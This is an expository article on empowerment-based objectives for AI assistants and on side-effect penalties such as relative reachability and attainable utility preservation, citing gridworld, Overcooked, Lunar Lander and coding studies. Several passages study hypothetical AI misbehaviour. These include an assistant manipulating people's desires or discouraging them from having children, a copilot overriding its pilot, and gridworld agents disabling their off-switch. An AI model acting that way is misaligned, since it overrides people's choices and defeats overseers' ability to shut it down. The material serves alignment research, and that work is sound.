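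Choosing the horizon also requires some knowledge of the task. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran AvE on the same grids with horizons from 1 to 12. The AvE helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids. A helper given the leader's own reward succeeded in both.

The larger tests were more favourable. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. A helper rewarded only for the entropy of the leader's next action did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. This may be because a leader waiting beside an apple has little choice, whereas one that has just eaten can head for any other apple. Finishing the task therefore increased the leader's measured choice, while in the hall it reduces it.

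In a game of tag, three helpers were rewarded for giving the leader more choice. They learned to shield it from pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers shared the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the choice reward gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it. So the choice reward may have been easier to learn from, even though it matched the goal less exactly.

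In another task, which involved no movement, a helper distributed three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of whom wanted only two kinds. The consumers' attempts to consume failed 34% of the time when the helper gave resources out at random, and 8% of the time when it knew their rewards. Helpers that maximised choice did about as well, with failure rates of 7% to 8%.

All these tests measured the helper's success by whether the leader or consumers got what they wanted, so they are evidence about achievement and not just about options. But the dead end was the only case where a goal conflicted with having more options nearby, and even there the loss was temporary.

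### Kitchens with simulated cooks

AvE estimates options from random behaviour, which may lead to many states that the person doesn't care about. Myers and colleagues instead trained networks to recognise the states that follow from the person's own behaviour. One network takes her latest action into account and another ignores it. The assistant's reward is the difference between their predictions, which estimates

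$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s^+ \mid s_t)}$$

For example, if a step to the left doubles the chance that she will later be in the garden, and she ends up there, the assistant receives $\log 2$, or one bit. Averaged over many actions and outcomes, this gives the mutual information in the definition of effective empowerment.

They first tested the method on grids like those of Du and colleagues. With two blocks, it learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than a helper that acted at random. A version that chose the most empowering action at each step, without considering later steps, did far worse, so looking ahead mattered here too.

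They then used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's part. The scores below are game rewards:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
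| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment had the highest score in every kitchen, between 21% and 40% above the random helper. Reward inference barely beat the random helper in one kitchen and did worse than it in the other two, so the comparison with reward inference is less informative than it looks. AvE's low scores show that an assistant that tries to raise people's options can also do badly if it measures those options in the wrong way.

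In the ring-shaped kitchen, the empowerment-driven helper waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. An assistant whose only goal was to finish dishes might have filled the other pot first. The helper added to the cook's pot because that increased the effect of the cook's actions.

These experiments again measured tasks completed. The tasks did not require anyone to give up options permanently, since a cook who finishes a dish can start another. The experiments also used simulated people. Real people may behave differently, and they might change their behaviour once they noticed what the assistant was doing.

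### A spacecraft and a copilot

Du and colleagues tested their method with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, in varying order. A copilot could override the player's controls but wasn't given the flags' location, so it had to infer where to go from the player's last 20 inputs.

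Both copilots earned a reward for successful landings, and one also earned a small bonus for options. To estimate options quickly enough for live play, Du and colleagues simulated ten random sequences of thruster firings from the current state and measured how widely the final positions varied. This measure is only a rough substitute for empowerment. It also reflects the craft's options, not the player's, because the player and the copilot steered the same craft.

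Players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus. They also rated the second copilot higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher with it too (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the bonus made the craft steadier and slower but gave them somewhat less control over its sideways movement.

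The bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7% for a simulated pilot that made a wrong move 30% of the time, but it made almost no difference for one that tended to repeat its last action.

Landing requires giving up options, since a craft on the ground can no longer go anywhere else. The bonus still helped because a steady craft is easier to land, and because the reward for landing outweighed the bonus at the end. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The study therefore supports giving options a small weight alongside a reward for the task, and gives a reason not to make options the whole objective.

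### Programmers and predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, applies the idea to language models that suggest code while someone types. These assistants often write too much, so a programmer who accepts a long suggestion then has to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong about what she wanted. Ellis and colleagues therefore trained assistants to stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

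They chose the training examples by taking a program, cutting it at a random point and asking a language model how likely each continuation was. The assistant then learned to write the longest stretch $i^*$ of the original text that the model found likely enough:

$$i^* = \max\left\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\right\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, divided into short pieces called tokens, $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability the model gives to the next $i$ tokens, and $\eta$ is a threshold. At $\eta = 0.32$, the next $i$ tokens must together have a probability above about 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.98 and 0.4, the first three together have a probability of 0.84 and all four only 0.34, so the assistant would learn to write three tokens and stop.

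This relates to empowerment because a token cannot carry more information about later text than its own entropy. A programmer who types predictable code therefore has little influence over the final program, and loses little if an assistant types it for her. But unpredictable text need not be important. The choice between naming a variable `total` or `result` may be as hard to predict as the choice between two algorithms, and the rule would leave both to her.

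Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 programming problems, with larger language models playing the programmer. The programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a few tokens. The table gives the share of problems solved, compared with the best of several alternatives, which included untrained assistants and assistants trained on completions of fixed or random length:

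| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: rule | Gemma: best alternative | Llama as programmer: rule | Llama: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The rule did better in every comparison, though the smallest gap, 21.8% against 19.8%, is only about as large as the standard error on each figure. The Llama programmer accepted more suggestions from untrained assistants limited to ten tokens, but solved fewer problems with them. A high acceptance rate is therefore not good evidence that an assistant helps people finish their work.

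Writing a program means committing to one design and giving up others. Unlike the hovering copilot, these assistants had no incentive to delay that commitment, because their training taught them to imitate selected text and did not reward them for the number of programs still possible. But since they learned when to stop typing rather than how to maximise options, their results are weaker evidence for maximising options.

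The study with real programmers did not measure either options or tasks completed. Eighteen people worked on one of two Python problems for up to 25 minutes alone, and then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant followed the rule, with a much looser threshold of $\eta = 4$, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. The main results were:

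| | Trained with the rule | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that participants accepted roughly 17 suggestions each from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. The trained assistant was therefore less intrusive, but it did not supply more code that people kept. Ellis and colleagues do not report whether the trained assistant helped participants solve the problems.

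Liking an assistant is also different from gaining power through it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, warns that training assistants for short-term user satisfaction may in the long run undermine people's empowerment, in the everyday sense of the word.

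## When options must be given up to reach a goal

In nearly all the experiments with assistants, people could reach a goal without permanently giving up other options, but many goals do require this. Someone who builds a house from a pile of timber can no longer build a boat from it, and an agent that takes an exit from the hall cannot come back.

### What waiting pays

An agent has 2.32 bits of empowerment in the hall and 0 bits in A, B, C or D. If it earns its empowerment at every step and never leaves, its return at $\gamma = 0.9$ is

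$$\frac{2.32}{1-0.9} \approx 23.2$$

If the agent leaves the hall at once, it earns 2.32 for its one step there and nothing afterwards. The total doesn't depend on which exit it takes or which goal its designer had in mind. Leaving later always gives a higher total than leaving sooner, so an agent that maximises only its options never leaves.

To get it to leave, the designer could add a reward of $w$ for each step it spends in the goal outcome, say A. Leaving at once then earns $2.32 + 9w$, which is more than 23.2 only if $w$ exceeds 2.32:

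| When the agent leaves for A | Return with $w = 0$ | Return with $w = 1$ | Return with $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.3 | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| After waiting ten steps | 15.9 | 19.1 | 25.3 |
| Never | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

The threshold is the same at every discount factor above 0. From the next step on, the agent earns either 2.32 per step in the hall or $w$ per step in A, and changing the discount factor scales both totals equally.

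But the threshold depends on an exchange rate between bits and reward, and nothing about the hall determines that rate. If the designer measured information in nats, the hall would be worth 1.61 a step, and an agent with $w = 2$ would leave instead of staying. Adding ten exits would also change the result. The hall would then be worth 3.91 bits a step, so an agent with $w = 3$ would stay instead of leaving, even though A is as good as before.

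### Gathering and never spending

Jacob Cannell proposed building an AI that empowers people, but critics think it would treat people as this agent treats itself. In comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner argued that such an AI would oppose him doing the things he wants power for, because he might use up his power doing them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, added that it would want him to accumulate resources without spending them, and to prefer this himself. Aristotle thought wealth was useful only for the sake of something else, so on his view, never spending resources would defeat the purpose of having them.

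Stephen Zhao, another commenter, pointed out that people sometimes want to commit themselves even though doing so leaves them fewer options. His examples include tourists who go deep into the ocean in a submarine and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree in protest. He also cited the lunar lander study, in which the copilot hovered when its bonus for options was too large.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* raises the same problem about its own method. According to Myers and colleagues, perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment is that a person's goal may limit her capacity to pursue other goals. Having a child leaves a family with far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to hinder people from having children.

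Effective empowerment counts only the influence of what people actually do, which helps in some cases but not in others. Suppose a couple choose among eight holiday destinations each year and pick each equally often, so their choice carries 3 bits of information. If they have a baby and only two of the destinations suit it, their choice will carry at most 1 bit. A couple who always go to the same lake have 0 bits before and after having a baby. An assistant that measured only holiday choices would therefore have a reason to discourage the first couple from having a child, but not the second. A child also brings many new decisions, and an assistant that counted those might favour parenthood instead. The assistant's advice would then depend on which variables its designer had chosen to measure.

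Cannell accepts part of this objection. His essay says that an AI built to empower a few specific people might try to end reproduction, because raising children uses so many resources. He expects this risk to shrink as the AI's concern widens to humanity in general. That might keep the AI from ending reproduction, but it would do little to protect the couple if the AI decided that humanity would have more options without their child.

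### Long-term and short-term values

Cannell agrees that an AI that maximised only people's empowerment would always favour saving over spending. But he says that empowerment is meant to stand in only for the long-term part of what people value. If $U$ is how much a person values each state, $P$ is her power there, and $f$ is a planner that finds the best course of action for a given score, he claims that for a wide class of values

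$$f\left(\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t)\right) \approx f\left(\sum_t \gamma^t U(s_t)\right) \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 1$$

In words, for a very patient planner, the best plan for power is also the best plan for what the person values.

The hall is a counterexample. If a person values only A, her best plan is to walk to A, but staying where she is maximises her empowerment. The two plans remain just as different as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Patient people with different goals may all fetch the same key, but each then uses it to go somewhere different. A planner that maximises power over all time keeps the key and stays where it is. The claim is most plausible for goals that don't use anything up, such as looking at paintings.

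Cannell also thinks that the hovering copilot tells us little, because the game is so short. If the craft had limited fuel, a crash meant death, and a safe landing led to years of further activity, then landing would be the best plan for empowerment as well. This is right as far as it goes. Suppose the craft has 3 bits of empowerment at each step in the air, 2 bits on the ground and 0 after a crash, with enough fuel for ten steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are:

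| Plan | Return in bits |
|---|---|
| Hover until the fuel runs out, then crash | 19.5 |
| Land at once | 20.0 |
| Hover for ten steps, then land | 26.5 |

The copilot therefore waits until the last moment to land, even if the pilot wanted to land straight away, and it lands then only because the alternative is worse for her options. If outcomes are judged only by the options they leave her, one such as A, which leaves her with none, would never be worth choosing.

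Cannell also answers that people who seem to spend their power are often converting it into another kind. The submarine trip costs money, but it gives the tourist knowledge and a story to tell. He grants that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception. But his answer makes the AI's support for the trip depend on a side effect. A tourist who wanted to see the ocean floor and never planned to tell anyone would have a weaker case for going, although the trip might matter just as much to her.

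The disagreement was sharpest about people who want to die. Cannell argued that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide, because most such people would choose to end their suffering without dying if they could. Elsewhere in the discussion, he remarked that humans usually try to stop one another from wanting to die, and another commenter replied that euthanasia is legal in several countries and is sometimes the moral choice. Cannell's argument here is based on what people would want if they could get relief, rather than on how many options they would have.

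Cannell has also suggested having the AI maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048. Its objective would then not depend on how they spent their power in 2049, and Byrnes agrees that this would remove the incentive to make them save forever. In the hall, a robot scored only on the exits open to a person at step 10 would have an incentive to keep her there until then, but not afterwards. But the date is hard to choose. If a couple wanted a child in 2045, the AI might resist for three years. Zhao warns that a short cutoff makes the AI short-sighted, a long one leads it to stop people from ever spending their money, and any fixed one causes odd behaviour near the deadline. A cutoff that adjusts to circumstances might work better, but he doubts it would be easy to design.

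Cannell replies that designers could match the AI's discount rate to people's own, so that it would sometimes give up long-term options for short-term ones. This could help when one choice gives more options sooner and the other gives more later. If one plan gives a person 3 bits this year and 1 bit a year afterwards, and another gives her 2 bits every year, an impatient AI will prefer the first plan and a patient one the second. Matching discount rates doesn't help in the hall, where leaving never gives the person more bits than staying. Even an AI with $\gamma = 0$ would be indifferent to whether she left.

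His most promising reply is that the AI could learn people's short-term values directly, which he thinks are much easier to model, and use empowerment only for the long term. The learned values would supply the $w$ needed for the hall and would allow for the expensive meal. But parents may care about their child for the rest of their lives, so dividing values by time would leave the goal of having a child to empowerment, which counts it as a loss of options.

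Cannell argues that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change anyway. Byrnes replies that these values also determine what people would do with their power, and so whether the distant future is worth having. An AI could also try to learn people's long-term values, but then it would have less need for empowerment as a separate objective. It could keep options open because they served what people valued, as the robot in an assistance game does. Byrnes suspects that the empowerment term would become unnecessary or even harmful if the learned values were good enough.

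### Changing what people want

Byrnes's second objection is that the AI might change a person's desires to make her more powerful. On Monday, the AI could gather resources to give her on Tuesday, or it could brainwash her into wanting more power, so that she gathers more resources herself from Tuesday onwards. He doesn't see how a measure of empowerment would distinguish the two in the way people would want.

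The hall example shows why a robot that maximises her empowerment could have reason to change her desires. Locking the exits would reduce her empowerment to 0 for as long as they stayed locked. Persuading her not to want A would not reduce it at all, because empowerment depends on what she could do and not on what she wants. The robot's return is 2.32 if she leaves at once and 23.2 if it persuades her to stay forever, even though she would then spend the rest of her life with every exit open and no wish to use any of them.

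Effective empowerment creates a different incentive, because Myers and colleagues calculate it from what the person actually does. Suppose she returns to the hall every morning and all four exits are open. Her effective empowerment is 0 bits a day if she always wants A, and 2 bits if her wishes vary evenly among the four exits. An assistant able to influence her wishes would gain by making them vary more, whether or not this made her happier.

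Steiner compares changing values to water running downhill. Water from many places can end up in the same ocean, and nobody can then tell where it started. Similarly, an AI that rewrote people to want power for its own sake would make a kind person and a cruel one want the same thing.

Cannell gives several reasons to expect less drastic changes. He replies to Byrnes that an AI more capable than any human could produce wealth for people more effectively than it could turn them into better producers. He replies to Steiner that the AI would have no incentive to change anyone's long-term goals, and would have to preserve a person's identity for its actions to count as empowering her. But he thinks it might use "clever words" to steer people towards greater power, and might eventually alter their minds. He expects such changes to be in their long-term interest, although he accepts that optimising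 for empowerment alone could strip away some human values.

The point about wealth answers only half of the objection. Even if the AI produced everything, it would still gain when people chose not to spend what it gave them. In the hall, the robot gets its extra 20.9 bits entirely by persuading her to stay, not by making her better at anything.

Preserving identity would rule out replacing her with someone else, but Steiner argues that the AI would then look for the most power-seeking person who still counted as her. By most standards, a woman who stops wanting children is still the same person, so preserving identity would not stop the AI from talking her out of having them. Cannell also concedes that the AI might have an incentive to make people as patient as it is. That could have much the same effect, since someone patient enough may put off having a child as long as waiting has any advantage.

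### Adding empowerment to a reward

The main technical remedy is to give an agent credit for both options and goals. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, have the agent maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\alpha R(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log\frac{p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

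$R$ is the ordinary reward, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $p$ is the probability that an ideal observer who saw the states before and after the agent's action would assign to that action. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much reward and influence count, respectively. With $\beta = 0$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The logarithm is large when the agent's action was hard to predict beforehand but easy to infer from its result. Its average is the mutual information between the agent's action and the next state, under the policy the agent follows. This average therefore measures effective empowerment at each step, so the agent has to vary its actions to score well.

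This makes a difference in the hall. With both weights set to 1, information in bits and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy at each step in the hall is as follows:

| Reward per step in A | Chance of waiting | Chance of leaving for A | Chance of leaving by another exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 15% | 85% | practically 0 |

This agent eventually leaves, unlike the one rewarded for its potential empowerment, which waits forever. With no reward for A, it leaves at random, which is little better if the goal is to reach A. With a reward of 1 for A, it has about a 50% chance of leaving for A at each step, so it usually gets there within a few steps.

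Leibfried and colleagues also describe a second design, which first trains a policy on influence alone. In each state, the agent then receives a bonus equal to the information that this policy's next action would carry. In the hall, this policy is the one in the table's first row, and the bonus is 1.29 bits a step. An agent with equal weights leaves only if $w$ exceeds 1.29, so with a reward of 1 it stays forever. With the first design and the same weights, an agent soon leaves. The designer therefore has to choose the form of the bonus as well as its size.

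The first design is technically difficult because $p$ depends on the policy, while the best policy depends on $p$. Leibfried and colleagues solve this by improving $p$ and the policy in turn, as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does, and then updating the value of every state. They prove that each state has a single optimal value if rewards are bounded, and that this procedure converges to it. The combined problem therefore has a solution for the designer's chosen weights, but the proof doesn't show how to choose them.

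In their grid example, the highest values are around the goal in the lower left when only reward counts, but in the upper right, where the agent can reach many other states, when only empowerment counts. Changing the weights on reward and empowerment moves the agent's preferred positions from one area towards the other.

Leibfried and colleagues tested both designs on simulated robots, using neural networks and ten runs of each method. Both designs improved early learning on three pendulum tasks. The first also sped up early learning for a four-legged "ant". Adding the second design's bonus to soft actor-critic, a standard learning method, helped a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. However, the first design did not consistently beat soft actor-critic, and adding the bonus did not always help. Leibfried and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because a task may give high rewards in states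 with low empowerment, in which case the two signals partly conflict.

They suggest that future work should vary the weights over time. If the weight on empowerment faded to 0 during training, the agent could use empowerment to learn how to control its body and then pursue only the reward. It would then have no reason to wait in the hall. But this solution needs a reward that describes the goal, and empowerment was appealing for assistants because the designer would not have to know the goal.

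Even when a reward is available, the weight given to options has to suit the task. In the lander study by Du and colleagues, the copilot's bonus for options had a weight of only 0.001. Cannell regards the hovering at higher weights as a tuning problem, since the method worked with the right setting. Zhao thinks it shows that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. Both can be right about the lander, where Du and colleagues could count successful landings and adjust the weight. An assistant helping a couple decide whether to have a child would have no such count to learn from, and by the time the couple knew whether the weight had been too high, it might be too late for them to have a child.

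## Objectives that limit the loss of options

A designer who mainly wants an agent not to destroy options does not have to reward it for having them. The agent can earn its reward from an ordinary task and pay a penalty for changing what it can still reach. Researchers developed this design to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase that stands on the shortest route across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

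$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a baseline state that stands for how things would otherwise have been, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight.

One reason to prefer a penalty to a ban is that some tasks need irreversible actions. A robot can walk round a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable weight $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the value of the omelette. A rule that the starting state must stay reachable would forbid the omelette however valuable it was.

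### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as a possible goal. The reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is the expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps the best policy needs and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. It is 1 if the agent is already in $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

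$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\left(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\right)$$

An agent in the hall with four exits can reach five of that world's seven states if it waits, but only one after it leaves for A. If the number of steps doesn't matter ($\gamma_r = 1$), the penalty for leaving is 4/7, or about 0.57. This penalty is the same for every exit, so the agent's choice of exit depends only on the task reward.

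In the Box gridworld, a simulated world made of square cells, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. Neither push is fully reversible, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state is therefore at its maximum either way, and agents with that penalty pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability gives a lower penalty for the push to the right, and agents with it took the longer path.

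### What to compare with

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalised for losing options through changes it did not cause. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once he has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. Agents given a relative reachability penalty with this baseline took the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The agents stopped interfering when the baseline was the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start, because the customer would then have eaten the sushi anyway.

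This inaction baseline can go wrong when the task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, a vase on a moving belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step after that. With discounted reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and then put it back, a behaviour called offsetting.

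A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this stepwise baseline so that the agent would be penalised for each effect only once and gain nothing by undoing it.

The baseline also affects how strongly the penalty deters the agent. Suppose an agent in the hall receives a reward of $w$ for every step it spends in A, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The inaction baseline penalises it by $0.57\beta$ at every step in A, so it leaves the hall only if $w$ exceeds $0.57\beta$. The stepwise baseline penalises it only once, so it leaves if $w$ exceeds $0.057\beta$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the second threshold falls to 0, so a patient enough agent will accept any one-off penalty for a lasting reward. Such an agent will leave the hall, but it might also break a great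 many vases for a small lasting gain.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

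$Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could get on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as it could, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. With one auxiliary goal for each state, the measure is close to relative reachability, except that it counts gains as well as losses.

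The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They attribute this to the ability to achieve one goal usually being correlated with the ability to achieve others. For example, a crate stuck in a corner lowers the best attainable return under many reward functions, probably including the one the designer should have written.

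In their gridworlds, the weight $\lambda$ has an upper limit of 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the run, so the agent can then earn nothing on any auxiliary goal. This makes the fraction in the formula 1, so finishing the task is worth $1-\lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes. If $\lambda$ is too small, the agent causes side effects again. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

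They tested several variants in five gridworlds. "Yes" means that the agent achieved the best outcome available:

| Agent | Keeps a crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off-switch alone | Does not put a rescued vase back | Does not stop a passing pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
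| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In this test, relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their baseline and with gains included, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about whether to describe options as states or as rewards.

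### Gains in ability

Penalising an agent for becoming more able can stop it from disabling its off switch, as the off-switch column shows. If the agent does nothing, someone switches it off, and it can then pursue no goal. Disabling the switch therefore raises its ability to pursue nearly every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses does not apply to this gain, while a penalty on any change is large. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalised for gains left it alone.

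The comparison has to cover enough future steps. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now seems to gain only one point. But at $\gamma = 0.996$, the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250 points. The version of AUP that compared only one step ahead failed this test. The version that passed simulated several further steps of inaction before comparing.

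A penalty on gains would also discourage an agent from hoarding money or copying keys as a means to its goal. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can hinder desirable changes more than a penalty on losses does. For example, a robot whose task is to build a bridge would be penalised for making many places easier to reach.

Minimising an agent's own empowerment would be a more direct way to keep it from gaining power. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested penalising influence, so that an agent would avoid positions from which it could easily cause side effects. Krakovna objected to a 2017 proposal to minimise empowerment, arguing that an agent needs control over the parts of the world its task concerns. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. An agent whose only choice is whether to pull a lever that floods a valley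 has at most 1 bit of empowerment, while a robot that can strike 32 harmless poses has 5 bits.

The hall shows how these measures differ. Suppose a robot in the hall can brick up exits or open new ones, and each penalty counts one point for each exit affected:

| What the robot does | Its empowerment afterwards | Penalty on losses | Penalty on losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.32 bits | 0 | 0 |
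| Bricks up B | 2 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Opens a new exit, E | 2.58 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Bricks up B and opens E | 2.32 bits | 1 | 2 |

A robot that minimised its empowerment would brick up B and then the other exits. Penalising only a fall in empowerment would avoid that, but the robot could still swap B for E without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, which then breaks. Relative reachability and AUP protect particular options, so gaining one doesn't cancel the loss of another.

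### Tasks that may come later

Neither penalty explains why a lost option matters if the agent completes its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, answer that someone may later give the agent another task in the same world. A robot that breaks the vase today cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. Their method adds a reward for being able to do such tasks:

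$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal state. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. The paper makes the goal prior $F$ uniform over all states, so the agent's options are measured by average goal achievement, much as in POWER.

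In this form the agent maximises its options, which leads it to interfere with events around it. Krakovna and colleagues analyse a world that passes permanently from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. The agent will do so unless tasks in the second state are at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as likely as tasks in the first, which is 100 times for a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent with this reward would take food from someone about to eat it, because a future task might involve the food.

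They remove the incentive with a baseline. They imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far, and credit the real agent with a future task only once both could have finished it. The reward for task $i$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

If the agent is 3 steps from a goal and the idle agent is 5 steps away, the reward is $\gamma^5$, so being closer earns nothing extra. In a deterministic world, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The relative reachability penalty for a goal that is $n$ steps away, or $n'$ steps from the baseline, is

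$$\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$$

The agent can't affect the first term, and the second term is the future-task reward. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that doing nothing earns the highest possible auxiliary reward in this case.

This is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when he does, and should not break the vase itself the other nine times. To do both, it would have to compare its actions with what the visitor was actually going to do that day, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

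Their experiments counted unwanted acts per run. In the two coin worlds, the agent collects coins that then vanish, so it can't avoid irreversible actions, and boxes stand in its way:

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi: interference | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
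| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory in the world with three coins. The neural network approximation could handle that world, but the agent still caused about one side effect per run, a large improvement on three. The remaining side effects suggest that the method becomes less reliable at about the point where a designer would start to need the approximation.

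### How much an open option is worth

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a weight for options from a version of the assistance game. The agent starts with only a goal prior, and at each step there is a probability $p$ that the person reveals the true reward. Until then, the agent should act as if its reward in each state were

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$$

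with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The first term is the average reward under the prior, and the second is the average of what the agent could achieve from there once it knew the goal. The future-task method is approximately a special case.

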